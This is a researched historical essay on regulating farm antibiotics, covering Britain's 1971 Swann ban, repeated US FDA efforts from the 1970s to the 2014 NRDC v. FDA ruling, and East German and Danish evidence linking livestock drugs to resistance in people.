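Kirchhelle attributes the outcome to how British committees worked. Each interest was represented, and everyone was expected to endorse the result. Doctors got a ban, vets gained prescription business, and drug companies could sell the replacement growth promoters. Farmers could choose between a new growth promoter and a prescription for an old drug at a higher dose.

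The ban took effect in 1971. It was incomplete even as a limit on growth promoters. The Alliance to Save Our Antibiotics points out that the government still allowed macrolides, a group of medically important antibiotics that includes tylosin and erythromycin. The European Economic Community (EEC), which Britain joined in 1973, had passed nearly identical rules in late 1970.

### Substitution by prescription

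Ernst Chain, who had shared the Nobel Prize for penicillin, predicted in 1970 that the ban would fail. He called the Swann report "hypocritical" and said farmers would get the same antibiotics as before, at a higher price, and would probably use more of them. His prediction was right, although he had defended growth promoters and made these remarks at a symposium sponsored by Cyanamid, the parent company of Lederle.

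Farm use of penicillins and tetracyclines seems to have dipped after the ban but soon begun to rise again. There is little reliable data for the 1970s and 1980s, but the Alliance to Save Our Antibiotics compares the Swann committee's figures for 1967 with government figures for 1996. Use of the penicillin family rose from 20 tonnes to 63, and use of tetracyclines from 22 to 300. Use of all other antibiotics rose much less, from 126 tonnes to 170. The drugs that the Swann committee had tried to protect went from a quarter of farm use to about two-thirds, and accounted for almost nine-tenths of the total increase.

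This pattern is consistent with substitution, in which people replace a banned use with a permitted one that has the same effect, but substitution can explain at most part of the growth. Farmers used only 42 tonnes of these drugs for all purposes in 1967, so even if they had relabelled all 42 tonnes as prevention, most of the later growth would remain unexplained. Livestock farming also kept intensifying, and crowded animals needed more medicine. The prescription rule did little to restrain the growth in drug use.

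The government also did not find out how the ban affected bacteria. In 1970 it planned to test imported meat for resistant organisms. Anderson, who called the scheme "eyewash", was to carry out the tests. Officials discussed extending the scheme to British meat, but quietly dropped the plan after two years. A committee set up in 1973 to oversee antibiotics received no money or powers and closed in the early 1980s.

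In the mid-1970s PHLS researchers tested random samples of British *E. coli* and found widespread transferable resistance to chloramphenicol, a vital drug against typhoid. The Swann committee had declined to stop vets from prescribing the drug, but conceded that this "may prove to have been mistaken". The finding did not lead to regular monitoring of *E. coli*, because the PHLS's budget was under review. Kirchhelle writes that Britain still routinely tracked resistance only in *Salmonella* more than a decade after the Swann report. British officials meanwhile recommended the Swann policy to other countries and called this "spreading the Swann gospel" in internal papers.

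### Did the ban set a useful precedent?

Defenders of the Swann report can argue that its principle mattered more than its immediate effect. Before 1969, critics had to prove that a growth promoter caused harm, but afterwards a European government could restrict one because harm was likely. The EEC wrote the same approach into its rules, and Kirchhelle suggests that the European Union's ban on all growth promoters, complete by 2006, can be seen as the end of a process that began with the British committees of the 1960s. A stricter ban might also have been politically impossible, since American regulators tried and failed to restrict the same drugs in the 1970s.

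But Europe adopted the Swann committee's mistakes along with its principle. The committee had sorted growth promoters into dangerous and harmless ones, and by the mid-1970s it was clear that some of the drugs it considered harmless bred resistance to medical drugs. The European Union did not act on this until the late 1990s, when it banned several drugs, including virginiamycin and zinc bacitracin, two of the replacements the committee had suggested. European rules also kept the exemption for preventive prescriptions.

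The compromise also made the policy harder to correct, because people who had fought for the ban were wary of criticising it. Williams Smith did not do so until 1980, in a *British Medical Journal* article titled "Why has Swann failed?" The partial ban would have been a reasonable first step if Britain had measured the results and then tightened the rules. Instead, from 1979 until the late 1990s, British governments mostly worked to block further reform.

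### British farms in 2025

British farms now use far less antibiotic than they did in the 1990s. The government's UK-VARSS report on veterinary antibiotic sales and resistance, published on 17 November 2026, put 2025 sales for food-producing animals at 15.9 milligrams per kilogram of livestock, according to EconoTimes' *UK Food-Producing Animal Antibiotic Sales Rise 2%, Still 56% Below 2014* (2026). The Veterinary Medicines Directorate's *UK-VARSS 2024 Highlights* shows that about nine-tenths of the fall since 2014 had happened by 2018.

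The Swann rules can't explain much of a fall that began more than forty years after they took effect. In 2016 the British Poultry Council, an industry body, announced a voluntary end to preventive use of medically important antibiotics. Pig farmers also began recording and cutting their use, and European legislators were negotiating limits on routine prevention. The Alliance to Save Our Antibiotics attributes much of the fall to reductions in preventive mass medication. If that is right, the large fall came only when farmers cut back on the practice that the Swann committee had condemned but left legal.

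Poultry farmers may again have substituted one type of antibiotic for another. Between 2012 and 2018 they used less of the medically important drugs but more ionophores, antibiotics that control a gut parasite and need no prescription, so the combined tonnage stayed roughly level. Doctors do not use ionophores, but some evidence suggests that they can promote resistance to drugs that doctors do use. The British government's Advisory Committee on Animal Feedingstuffs was still examining that question in September 2026 (*coccidiostats and antimicrobial resistance*, 2026).

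Sales figures also don't show exactly what animals receive. Farmers may use a drug in a later year or not at all, and the records don't always show which species got it. In 2025 total sales rose 2%, although reported use fell 11% in pigs and 18% in meat poultry. Milligrams also measure weight rather than doses, so a switch to more potent drugs would lower the figure even if farmers treated as many animals as before.

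Resistance on farms has fallen too. In 2014–15, 57.7% of *E. coli* samples from pigs, meat chickens and turkeys were multidrug-resistant, meaning they resisted at least three classes of antibiotic. The share fell to 26.6% in 2023–24 and rose to 29.0% in 2024–25. The directorate cautions that one increase does not establish a new trend. The two latest periods both include 2024, so the change depends on how the 2025 samples differed from the 2023 samples.

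There had been an earlier warning, though. Poultry World's *UK reports continued drop in livestock antibiotic use* notes that the share of *E. coli* susceptible to every drug tested fell from 43% in 2022–23 to 36% in 2023–24, because of rising resistance in meat chickens. The multidrug-resistant share was still falling. Both shares can fall at once because bacteria that resist only one or two classes of antibiotic count in neither.

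The long decline suggests that resistance on farms can fall when antibiotic use is halved, although a national trend without a comparison group can't prove the cause. Resistant infections in people have increased, however. England recorded 21,129 resistant bloodstream infections in 2025, 16.8% more than in 2019, according to Xinhua's *Over 400 cases of life-threatening antibiotic-resistant bloodstream infections reported weekly in England* (2026). Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, in *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), found progress in reducing antibiotic use in animals but very little in reducing resistant infections in people. Doctors' prescribing and hospital hygiene also affect those infections, and the UK-VARSS samples can't show how many of them involve bacteria or resistance genes from farms.

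## The US attempts to ban farm antibiotics, 1970 to 2014

The FDA tried three times in the 1970s to restrict penicillin and tetracyclines in animal feed, and failed each time. It left its last proposals pending for 34 years, then dropped them in 2011. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the law allowed this. While those proposals were pending, the FDA banned one antibiotic from use in poultry because of resistance, after a five-year dispute with the manufacturer.

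American law seemed to favour the FDA because it put most of the burden of proof on the producer. The agency's *Final Decision of the Commissioner*, which ended that fight in 2005, explains the rules. Before a company can sell an animal drug, it must show that the drug is safe for people as well as animals. If new evidence later raises serious questions about safety, the FDA can propose to withdraw its approval. The company can ask for a formal hearing, but there it must again show that the drug is safe. In the 1970s, however, opponents of a ban shifted the burden of proof to the regulator.

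### Rival science, 1970 to 1975

In April 1970, after the Swann report, the FDA set up a task force of officials, academics and industry representatives. Its chairman, Cornelius Van Houweling, ran the FDA's veterinary bureau and had advised against a ban unless there was firm proof of harm. Eight of the task force's members visited Britain in February 1971. Kirchhelle writes that they were surprised to find so little monitoring of resistance since the Swann report. John Bennett of the CDC summarised the trip and concluded that American farm practices posed no imminent health problem. He thought a lesser problem probably existed, but that nobody knew its size well enough to justify costly action.

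The bitterly divided task force narrowly approved its final report in January 1972. It called the danger logical though "not fully documented", and recommended requiring prescriptions for penicillin, tetracyclines and several other drugs unless their makers proved them safe and effective.

That June the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the US government, commissioned a review of the report. The Academy's president asked the FDA commissioner, Charles Edwards, to wait for the review, and Edwards agreed. The review's chairman, Maxwell Finland, was a friend of Thomas Jukes, the co-discoverer of the growth effect. The Academy let Finland nominate other reviewers and sent him a hostile letter Jukes had written about the task force. In less than four months, Finland's committee endorsed an Academy paper opposing the bans.

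Finland's committee only had to show that eminent scientists disagreed, not refute the task force, because Edwards had little public support for a ban and did not want to act during a dispute.

In April 1973 the FDA issued a rule that it would propose withdrawing approval for low-dose antibiotics in feed unless drug companies resolved the safety issues within two years, according to *NRDC v. FDA* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2012). By 1974 eight companies had submitted 21 animal studies, and FDA scientists found omissions or deficiencies in almost every one. Under the rule, these flaws should have counted against the drugs, but Kirchhelle recounts that the veterinary bureau cited the lack of reliable data and decided not to pursue a ban. The drugs stayed on sale throughout, so the companies lost nothing by submitting weak studies.

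### Kennedy's proposals of 1977

Evidence that resistance was spreading from farms kept the issue under discussion. In 1975 researchers at the University of Illinois compared gut bacteria from several small groups of people. Workers on farms that used antibiotics and patients taking antibiotics carried the highest proportion of resistant bacteria, and people exposed to neither carried the lowest. Levels were also raised in people who lived on farms but did not handle animals and in people who lived with the patients, which suggested that resistant bacteria spread beyond those directly exposed.

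The next commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, wanted outside support for a ban without another public fight among experts. He turned to a standing advisory committee, and the FDA staffed what officials called a "friendly" subcommittee to study the question. The subcommittee recommended banning penicillin and tetracyclines as growth promoters and limiting their preventive use. Early in 1977 the full committee accepted the restrictions on penicillin but rejected most of those on tetracyclines. Some members admitted they had not read the background papers.

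Donald Kennedy, a Stanford biologist, became commissioner that April and announced within eleven days that he would go ahead anyway. He described the effectiveness of antibiotics as a kind of commons, a shared resource that farmers were using up, leaving less for medicine. In August the FDA proposed to withdraw approval for all low-dose penicillin in feed, and in October it proposed the same for most low-dose uses of tetracyclines.

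These proposals went further than Britain's ban because they covered preventive use as well as growth promotion. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's opinion in *NRDC v. US FDA* (2014), the FDA warned in its penicillin notice of particular danger if farmers replaced low doses with higher ones. The FDA separately planned to require a vet's prescription for feeds containing these drugs.

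About twenty drug firms, farm organisations and individuals asked for hearings. In November 1978 the FDA granted their requests and promised to set a date "as soon as practicable", but it never set one.

### Food prices

In April 1977 Lederle's parent company, American Cyanamid, claimed that banning antibiotics in feed would cost consumers $2.1 billion a year. It urged farmers to write to Congress, gave them a list of arguments and advised them on how to address the envelope. By June, Kirchhelle reports, Kennedy was complaining that most of the hostile letters he received came from a campaign by one major manufacturer.

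Cyanamid's figure was for a ban on all antibiotics, but the FDA proposed restricting only two kinds. The FDA estimated that farmers who switched to other drugs would pay $65 million to $74 million more a year. That was roughly 30 cents for each of about 220 million Americans, compared with $9.50 using Cyanamid's figure.

Economists at the US Department of Agriculture, who were sceptical of a ban, explained much of the gap. The highest industry estimates came from models in which the ban covered every growth promoter, output fell sharply, or farms never adapted. Models of a partial ban to which farmers adapted showed little or no cost to consumers. A panel of animal scientists convened by the National Research Council broadly defended antibiotics in feed, but expected "little if any effect" on pig production if farmers lost only penicillin and tetracyclines.

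Cyanamid's larger cost estimate still mattered politically. Inflation was a national worry, and the Carter administration required a special assessment of any regulation likely to cost more than $100 million. The FDA's estimate was below that threshold, and Cyanamid's was far above it. The FDA also had no comparable figure for the benefits of a ban, because nobody could say how many infections it would prevent or when.

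### Congress and the FDA's budget

Jamie Whitten, a Mississippi Democrat with close ties to farming, chaired the House subcommittee that controlled the FDA's budget. According to *Inside an Early Attempt to Restrict Antibiotic Use on Farms* (Schwartz, 2014), Whitten threatened to cut that budget if the FDA went ahead with its proposals. A former aide to Kennedy recalled that Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, also feared for the rest of his department. The administration agreed to delay the proposals until there was more research, and Whitten's committee set aside $250,000 for a new study by the National Academy of Sciences.

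Charles Rose, who chaired the House subcommittee on dairy and poultry, held hearings in 1978 at which 26 of 29 witnesses opposed the FDA's restrictions. Before the vote on a resolution to delay the restrictions, he showed a film in which experts said that no resistance problem had emerged since the 1950s. He also told members that the bans would cost about $2 billion a year. According to Kirchhelle, the resolution passed unanimously and the Senate endorsed it.

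Congressional appropriations committees asked the FDA to delay a ban in 1978, 1980 and 1981. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York later noted that neither the full House nor the full Senate adopted these requests, and none became law. The FDA complied anyway because these committees decided its funding.

This was probably the most effective tactic, because Whitten did not have to change drug law or win the scientific argument, and a few members could keep the evidence from ever reaching a hearing. Supporters of a ban were also hard to mobilise. Farmers and drug companies knew what they stood to lose, but people could not know whether they were among those a ban might save from an infection. When the FDA held informal hearings on its prescription plan, 174 witnesses opposed it and 15 supported it.

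### Proof of harm, 1980 to 1985

The committee for the Academy's new study was to assess only low doses of penicillin and tetracyclines, and to say whether further studies of human health were feasible. To avoid charges of bias, the organisers left out many experts who had already worked on the question.

The Academy's committee reported in March 1980 that the dangers to human health were "neither proven nor disproven". It found that low doses made resistance more common in the *E. coli* and *Salmonella* of animals that received them, but said that a comprehensive study of the effects on people was not feasible. Resistant bacteria and genes spread by so many routes that researchers would struggle to find a comparison group unaffected by farm antibiotics, or to separate the effects of low doses from those of treatment. Congress responded by providing $1.5 million for a "definitive" study,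 although the committee had said that such a study was not feasible.

The demand for proof was thus stricter than the law, and probably no evidence could have met it. The FDA only had to raise serious questions about safety before the burden of proof passed to the companies, although Kirchhelle blames the defeat partly on a legal requirement to prove harm. An internal FDA memo from June 1977 warned that the agency might not have enough evidence to avoid a hearing. A hearing would probably have meant a long process, but the agency would not necessarily have lost.

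In September 1984 Scott Holmberg of the CDC published a study linking resistant *Salmonella* infections in people to cattle fed antibiotics. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, then asked the government to suspend penicillin and tetracyclines in feed immediately. The law allows such a suspension without a prior hearing, but only for an "imminent hazard". The FDA commissioner did not find that the drugs posed one, and in November 1985 Health Secretary Margaret Heckler rejected the petition. Her decision was easier to defend than the earlier delays, since resistance had been building for decades and the emergency power was meant for sudden dangers. But the FDA did not then return to the ordinary hearings, and the 1977 proposals stayed open.

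### Which objections had scientific merit?

Until Holmberg's study appeared in 1984, opponents of a ban could fairly say that nobody had traced a human illness to low doses of antibiotics in feed. The National Research Council panel noted that people had caught resistant *Salmonella* from animals, but that investigators had not tied those cases to low-dose feeding. Britain's Type 29 outbreak could not be tied to it either, because growth promoters had never been legal for calves.

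The panel also found no evidence that resistance had fallen in Britain since the Swann report. This was a fair challenge to promises of quick results from a ban, but Britain had barely tried to measure the effect. FDA and Canadian officials who visited in 1974 to look for useful data found almost none. The panel had stronger evidence about antibiotic use, since British farms used a record tonnage in 1975.

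Even Herbert Williams Smith, who had documented resistance on British farms, gave the opponents some support. He swallowed resistant bacteria and found no lasting change in his gut bacteria. He told the FDA's task force that people got most of their transferable resistance from other people. He still wanted to shrink the reservoir of resistance in animals, because genes from it might later spread to people more easily.

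Another good objection was that replacement drugs might preserve the same resistance, since one plasmid can carry resistance to several antibiotics. This was a reason to doubt that banning two kinds of drug would work, and arguably a reason to ban more.

Opponents' other arguments were weaker. Jukes said that any danger would have become apparent long ago, but the United States had no national system for tracking resistance in animals, food and people. Opponents also blamed doctors for most resistance, but Joyce Lashof, of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, answered in 1980 that this did not matter if farms also contributed significantly.

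### The fluoroquinolone case

The FDA had more success with the fluoroquinolones, a class of antibiotics that doctors also rely on. It licensed two for poultry in 1995 and 1996, despite warnings from the CDC. One was enrofloxacin, which Bayer sold as Baytril. Farmers used it to treat sick birds rather than to promote growth.

In 1996 federal agencies set up a national system to monitor antibiotic resistance. A year later they added *Campylobacter*, which people often catch from poultry. On 31 October 2000 the FDA's veterinary centre proposed to withdraw enrofloxacin from poultry, and Bayer asked for a hearing.

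The FDA took until February 2002 to grant the request. Witnesses were cross-examined in spring 2003, and the judge ruled against Bayer in March 2004. He found that more than a million Americans a year had *Campylobacter* infections and that poultry was a source. He also found that treating birds with enrofloxacin produced resistant *Campylobacter*, which could pass to people and had "the potential to adversely affect human health".

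The law allows the FDA to withdraw a drug on either of two grounds. The FDA can show that the drug "is unsafe", which requires evidence of harm, or that it is "not shown to be safe", which requires new evidence that gives a reasonable basis for serious questions that the company must then answer. The FDA chose the second ground, as it had in its 1977 proposals, so the judge did not have to find that the drug had harmed a particular number of people.

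Bayer fought the withdrawal with 234 pages of objections to the judge's decision, some of which did not refer to the evidence. It also wanted the commissioner to apply standards of proof from injury lawsuits and to consider the drug's economic benefits. The commissioner refused in the FDA's final decision of July 2005 and ruled that even benefits to human health were irrelevant to whether the drug was safe.

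The price argument that had worked well in Congress therefore failed in a hearing. It might have done better in the 1970s, because the FDA's 1973 rule called for balancing safety against a drug's benefits.

FDA's *Enrofloxacin for Poultry; Final Decision on Withdrawal of New Animal Drug Application* (2005) set the withdrawal for 12 September, almost five years after the first notice. The Animal Health Institute, the drug industry's trade association, warned in its *AHI Statement Regarding Final Decision By The Commissioner On Fluoroquinolones In Poultry* (2005) that more birds would suffer and die. The American College of Poultry Veterinarians' *Petition for Stay of Action* (2005), submitted later in August by poultry vets and others, asked for a delay.

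This case was simpler than the one Kennedy had faced because it involved one company's drug, given to poultry, and a germ that officials were already monitoring. The 1977 proposals threatened products from many companies, and the main evidence concerned resistance genes that could move between species of bacteria.

### Why withdrawing an approval is harder than refusing one

In both cases the company is entitled to a hearing and must ultimately show that its drug is safe. In practice, the cases differ in what happens while the two sides argue.

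| | Refusing a new drug | Withdrawing an approved drug |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act first | The company, with evidence of safety | The FDA, with new evidence of risk |
| Deadline for the FDA's first decision | 180 days to approve it or offer a hearing | None |
| During the dispute | The drug stays off the market | Farmers keep using it |
| Who bears the cost of delay | The company | People exposed to resistant bacteria |

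A company with an approved drug can gain from a hearing it expects to lose, because each year of delay protects its income from sales. American sales of growth promoters were worth about $118 million in 1977. Approval also creates customers who come to depend on the drug and will defend it, which gives the company support that applicants for a new drug lack.

Antibiotic use kept growing during the delay. According to the National Academies, feed and other non-medicinal uses rose from 3,310 tonnes in 1970 to 5,580 in 1978. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reported that American food animals received about 13,000 tonnes of antibiotics in 2009. That total includes antibiotics used for treatment, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier figures.

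### NRDC v. FDA

Public-interest groups petitioned the FDA in 1999 and 2005 to withdraw penicillin, tetracyclines and other medically important antibiotics from low-dose use in feed. The FDA had given neither petition a final answer by May 2011, when the NRDC and four other groups sued. That November the FDA rejected both petitions, and in December it withdrew the 1977 proposals. The evidence was old, largely because the FDA had waited so long, and the agency said it would need updating. It also said that hearings would take years and consume too many resources, and that it could make faster progress by cooperating with industry.

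The case depended on whether one sentence of the law placed the FDA's finding before or after a hearing. Under the law, the FDA "shall, after due notice and opportunity for hearing", withdraw approval "if the Secretary finds" that a drug is not shown to be safe. The groups argued that the finding came first, so the FDA had made its finding in 1977 and had to hold the hearings. The government argued that only a finding made after a hearing counted, so the FDA could choose whether to hold one.

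The district court sided with the groups in March 2012. It ordered the FDA to start withdrawal proceedings for the drugs and to withdraw them unless the companies could show the drugs were safe. On 24 July 2014 the appeals court reversed this decision by two votes to one.

Judge Gerard Lynch, writing for the majority, accepted that the sentence was ambiguous but noted that it mentioned only one finding, which made withdrawal compulsory. He thought Congress was unlikely to have meant a preliminary opinion formed before the company could answer. He added that agencies normally decide which cases justify the time and money. The majority took no position on whether the long delay was "politically-inspired foot-dragging or wise caution".

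Chief Judge Robert Katzmann objected in his dissent that this reading let the FDA leave a drug on sale however dangerous it proved. He argued that it made little sense for Congress to forbid the FDA from approving a drug not shown to be safe and then let it ignore the same problem after approval. He also cited the FDA's own regulation, under which the commissioner "shall" offer a hearing on withdrawal after finding that a drug is not shown to be safe.

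Legal Planet's *FDA Discretion and Animal Antibiotics* (2014) said one of that side's best arguments was that the FDA could not legally approve these uses if a company applied for them today. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Antibiotics in Animal Feed and Thin Statutory Interpretation* (2014) was harsher, saying the ruling "sanctions egregious agency delay".

The majority's reading fits how agencies usually bring cases, but it left a large gap in the law. The FDA must withdraw a drug that fails a hearing, yet it can avoid that duty by never holding one. By the time of the ruling, it was already asking drug companies to voluntarily stop marketing antibiotics for growth promotion instead.

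## How East German and Danish monitoring linked farm drugs to resistance in people

In 1980 the National Academy of Sciences' committee doubted that researchers could find people unaffected by farm antibiotics to serve as a comparison group. East Germany soon provided one by accident when pig farms in some regions, but not others, began using an antibiotic that doctors never prescribed. Microbiologists tested bacteria from both groups of regions.

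Danish researchers faced a harder problem in the 1990s because farmers and doctors were using closely related drugs. They compared farms that used the agricultural drug with farms that did not. Denmark then set up a permanent monitoring programme.

### Nourseothricin in East Germany

By 1980 East Germany needed about 170 tonnes of the antibiotic oxytetracycline a year as a growth promoter, and its drug industry often ran short. A state institute developed a substitute, nourseothricin, which is one of the streptothricins. Doctors do not use streptothricins because these drugs damage the kidneys. Webb, Angulo and colleagues (2017), in *Illustrative examples of probable transfer of resistance determinants from food animals*, found no report that anyone in East Germany gave people or animals any other streptothricin.

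This came close to a natural experiment, in which circumstances separate exposed groups from unexposed ones much as a researcher would. Penicillin-resistant bacteria in a town may result from drug use on farms or from local doctors' prescriptions. But doctors in East Germany did not prescribe nourseothricin, so any selection for resistance to it had to come from its use in pigs.

The microbiologists could also follow a specific gene, which codes for an enzyme that inactivates nourseothricin. The gene sits on a transposon, a piece of DNA that can move between plasmids and chromosomes. Before pig farms used the drug, researchers had reported resistance to it only rarely, and never in a form that bacteria could pass to each other.

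The years in the table, when the team first found the resistance, come from Witte (2014), in *Ecology of antibiotic resistance*. The survey results come from a summary by Webb and colleagues. Wolfgang Witte was a member of the original team.

| Bacteria tested | First found | Share resistant |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* from pigs | 1983 | 33% of 306 |
| *E. coli* from pig farm workers | 1984 | 18% of 377 |
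| *E. coli* from workers' families | 1984 | 17% of 334 |
| *E. coli* from people with no contact with pigs | 1985 | 16% of 266 |
| *E. coli* from urinary infections | 1985 | Unclear |
| *Shigella* from people with diarrhoea | 1987 | Not given |

Webb and colleagues report that 1% of 28 samples from urinary infections were resistant. This can't be right, since a single resistant sample would be almost 4%.

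The team found no resistant *E. coli* in pigs or people from regions that did not use the drug. This is the strongest part of the evidence, because a nationwide rise in resistance would have appeared there too.

The *Shigella* finding shows that the gene had moved between species of bacteria. *Implications of Veterinary Medicine in the comprehension and stewardship of antimicrobial resistance* explains that *Shigella* infects only primates, so it probably picked up the gene in a human gut. By 1990 the team had also found the resistance in *Salmonella* from people with diarrhoea.

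Farm workers carried the resistance hardly more often than people who had no contact with pigs. The gap should have been much larger if people had caught it mainly by handling animals, so most of the spread must have happened in other ways, perhaps through meat, water polluted with manure or contact between people. A study of farm workers alone would have missed most of the people affected.

The sources disagree about when this began. Witte's slides show no resistance in 1982 and the first cases in pigs in 1983, the year some histories say farmers started using the drug. Webb and colleagues date both the first use and the first resistant bacteria to 1981, and *History of the streptothricin antibiotics and evidence for the neglect* gives the same year for first use. But the accounts agree that resistance appeared in pigs within about a year of the first feeding, and in people with no link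 to farms within about two years.

The evidence has gaps. Few researchers had looked for this resistance before the 1980s, so it may have existed unnoticed. Nobody has figures for how much nourseothricin the farms used. The gene also travelled with genes for resistance to streptomycin and spectinomycin, so those drugs could have helped it spread, and the early studies did not record which other antibiotics people and animals were taking. But the resistance was not found in regions without nourseothricin, so the other drugs are unlikely to be the whole explanation unless their use followed the same regional pattern.

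### Why East German policy did not change

The findings attracted attention abroad, but East German farms kept using nourseothricin. Officials still put cheap meat and exports first and were unwilling to rethink how the country raised animals.

They also had a medical argument. Resistance to nourseothricin deprived no patient of a treatment, since no patient could take it. In 1986 the researchers saw no sign that the plasmids also made bacteria resistant to essential medical drugs. Nourseothricin came close to meeting the Swann committee's test for an acceptable growth promoter, and it replaced oxytetracycline, which doctors did use. Because nourseothricin had no medical use, the evidence was very clear but also easy to ignore.

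Later findings weakened that argument. Webb and colleagues report that researchers often found the resistance genes beside others that protect bacteria against trimethoprim or kanamycin, both medical drugs. The genes also kept spreading after farms stopped using nourseothricin at the end of the 1980s. Researchers found streptothricin resistance in *Campylobacter* in 1992, and later in several other species, including the one that causes cholera.

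### Vancomycin resistance on Danish farms

Vancomycin was one of the last drugs that worked against MRSA, strains of *Staphylococcus aureus* that resist most penicillins and related antibiotics. Doctors had used it for 30 years with very little resistance and expected this to last, according to *Den internationale overvågning af antibiotikaresistens* (Frimodt-Møller, 2011), a Danish review of resistance monitoring. Then, in the late 1980s, European hospitals began reporting vancomycin-resistant enterococci (VRE). Enterococci live harmlessly in the guts of most warm-blooded animals but can cause serious infections in hospital patients. Doctors most feared that VRE would pass the resistance to MRSA, which researchers had shown was possible in the laboratory. In 2002, American doctors found that *S. aureus* in a patient's wound had acquired the resistance gene from enterococci.

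Vancomycin use in European hospitals was too low to easily explain the spread of vancomycin-resistant enterococci (VRE). In 1993 British researchers published the first report of VRE outside hospitals and in animals. Farmers were not using vancomycin, but many were using avoparcin, a growth promoter with a similar structure. Bacteria with the resistance gene *vanA* can survive both drugs.

Danish doctors used 24 kilograms of vancomycin in 1994, according to *Use of antimicrobial growth promoters in food animals and Enterococcus faecium resistance* (Wegener, Aarestrup and colleagues, 1999). Danish farmers used 24,117 kilograms of avoparcin that year, up from 19,572 in 1993, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Environmental Assessment of Veterinary Medicinal Products in Denmark*. Wegener and colleagues note that Denmark fed its animals more avoparcin than the total amount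 of vancomycin doctors gave patients in Europe and the United States.

Danish researchers found VRE in livestock in 1994 and 1995, a year or two after the British report. They compared conventional poultry flocks with organic flocks, which were raised without growth promoters. They then compared farms that used avoparcin with farms that did not. Wegener and colleagues report the results.

| Comparison | VRE with growth promoter | VRE without it |
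|---|---|---|
| Conventional and organic poultry flocks | 5 of 8 | 0 of 6 |
| Pig herds with and without avoparcin | 8 of 12 | 2 of 10 |
| Meat chicken farms with and without avoparcin | 11 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

The organic comparison was small, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If farm type made no difference, all five positive flocks would be conventional only about 3% of the time. Levy (2014), in *Reduced Antibiotic Use in Livestock*, writes that 80% of the conventional chickens carried resistant bacteria. That appears to be the figure for the worst flock, since Wegener and colleagues report that 20% to 80% of samples were positive in the affected flocks.

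Organic farms differ from conventional ones in many ways besides growth promoters, so comparisons between farms that did and did not use avoparcin matter more. *Avoparcin used as a growth promoter is associated with the occurrence* (1997) reports that the poultry farms using avoparcin also differed in their use of broad-spectrum antibiotics, which confused the comparison. After the researchers adjusted for this difference, VRE was 2.9 times as likely on farms that used avoparcin, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 5.9. For pigs the figure was 3.3, with a range of 0.9 to 12.3, so the pig study alone could not rule out chance.

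The pattern also held between countries. In all eight avoparcin-using countries they had checked, researchers found VRE in livestock. They found none in Sweden, which had banned growth promoters in 1986, or in the United States, which had never approved avoparcin because of evidence that it could cause cancer.

### From animals to people

These comparisons showed that avoparcin bred resistant bacteria in animals. Researchers needed other kinds of evidence to show that people were getting the resistance from animals, and Wegener and colleagues bring several together.

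A study of two Dutch nursing homes found VRE in none of the 42 residents of a vegetarian home and in 6 of the 62 residents of the other. The numbers are small, but the result is hard to explain if the bacteria came only from hospitals.

The best evidence about which way resistance spread between animals and people came from a single-letter difference in the DNA of the resistance genes. At one position, some bacteria have a G and others a T. All 193 samples from poultry had the G, and 32 of 33 samples from pigs had the T. Among samples from people, 29 had the G and 16 had the T. If animals had been catching the resistance from people, both versions should have turned up in both pigs and poultry. Every human sample from a Muslim country, where people presumably ate little pork, had the poultry version.

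Swallowed bacteria also seem to survive long enough to pass on their genes. In one experiment, VRE from animals lived in the human gut for at least three weeks. Herbert Williams Smith had found no lasting change when he swallowed resistant bacteria, but even during a short stay, bacteria can pass a gene to a person's own gut bacteria.

Nobody knows how long VRE had been on farms. European regulators approved avoparcin in 1974, and doctors found the first resistant infection in 1986. Between those years, almost nobody tested enterococci from animals, because scientists did not think of them as a danger in food. According to Frimodt-Møller, regulators examined new growth promoters carefully before approval, but nobody monitored what happened afterwards.

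### How DANMAP works

Denmark banned avoparcin in May 1995, and in September its health and agriculture ministries founded DANMAP, the Danish Integrated Antimicrobial Resistance Monitoring and Research Programme. It was the first programme in any country to continuously track both antibiotic use and resistance in animals, food and people.

Hammerum, Heuer and colleagues (2007), in *Danish Integrated Antimicrobial Resistance Monitoring and Research Program*, describe how it worked after 11 years. Five bodies ran it together: the Statens Serum Institut, which handles infectious disease in people, the national food and veterinary institutes, the food inspection authority and the medicines agency. They collected bacteria at each stage between the farm and the patient:

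- **Animals:** healthy pigs, cattle and poultry at slaughter, and sick animals whose vets had sent in samples.
- **Food:** Danish and imported meat from wholesalers and shops.
- **People:** patients in hospitals and in the community and, from 2002, healthy volunteers.

The programme tests both disease-causing bacteria, such as *Salmonella*, and ordinary gut bacteria, such as *E. coli* and enterococci. These gut bacteria rarely make healthy carriers ill, but almost every animal and person has them, so researchers can directly compare resistance in pigs, pork and human volunteers. They can also detect resistance before it reaches patients. Britain's older monitoring routinely covered only *Salmonella* and would have missed vancomycin-resistant enterococci (VRE).

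For its first few years DANMAP had only sales figures from drug companies, which did not show which species received the drugs. In 2000 Denmark began building VetStat, a database that collects records from pharmacies, feed mills and vets. Each record gives the farm, the animals' species and age group, the type of disease, the drug, the amount, the date and the prescribing vet. Researchers can therefore compare changes in a drug's use in one species with changes in resistance in that species.

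The records are also useful for managing drug use. Antibiotic use in Danish pigs rose by 27% between 2002 and 2004, and VetStat showed large differences between regions. The differences suggested local causes, and in 2005 the authorities gave vets new prescribing guidelines.

Denmark's records of its own drug use can miss the source of resistance when animals were treated abroad. In 2012, 36% of samples of Danish chicken meat contained *E. coli* resistant to cephalosporins, a group of medically important antibiotics that Danish poultry farmers had never used. Levy explains that researchers traced the bacteria through generations of birds to breeding stock imported from Scotland, where the birds had received the drugs early in life.

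Monitoring a problem also does not guarantee that anyone fixes it. DANMAP reported in 2000 that antibiotic use in people was rising, and later sent doctors further reports. Hammerum and colleagues found that hospital use per patient-day still rose 39% between 1997 and 2004. This was partly because hospitals were treating more patients in shorter stays.

### Sales data and use data

American farms bought 29.9 million pounds (about 13,600 tonnes) of antibiotics in 2011. Levy writes that in 2014, national sales totals were the only public data on antibiotics in US livestock. They did not show who gave which drug to which animals, or why. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimated in 2001 that 93% of livestock antibiotics went to healthy animals, but nobody could check this against farm records.

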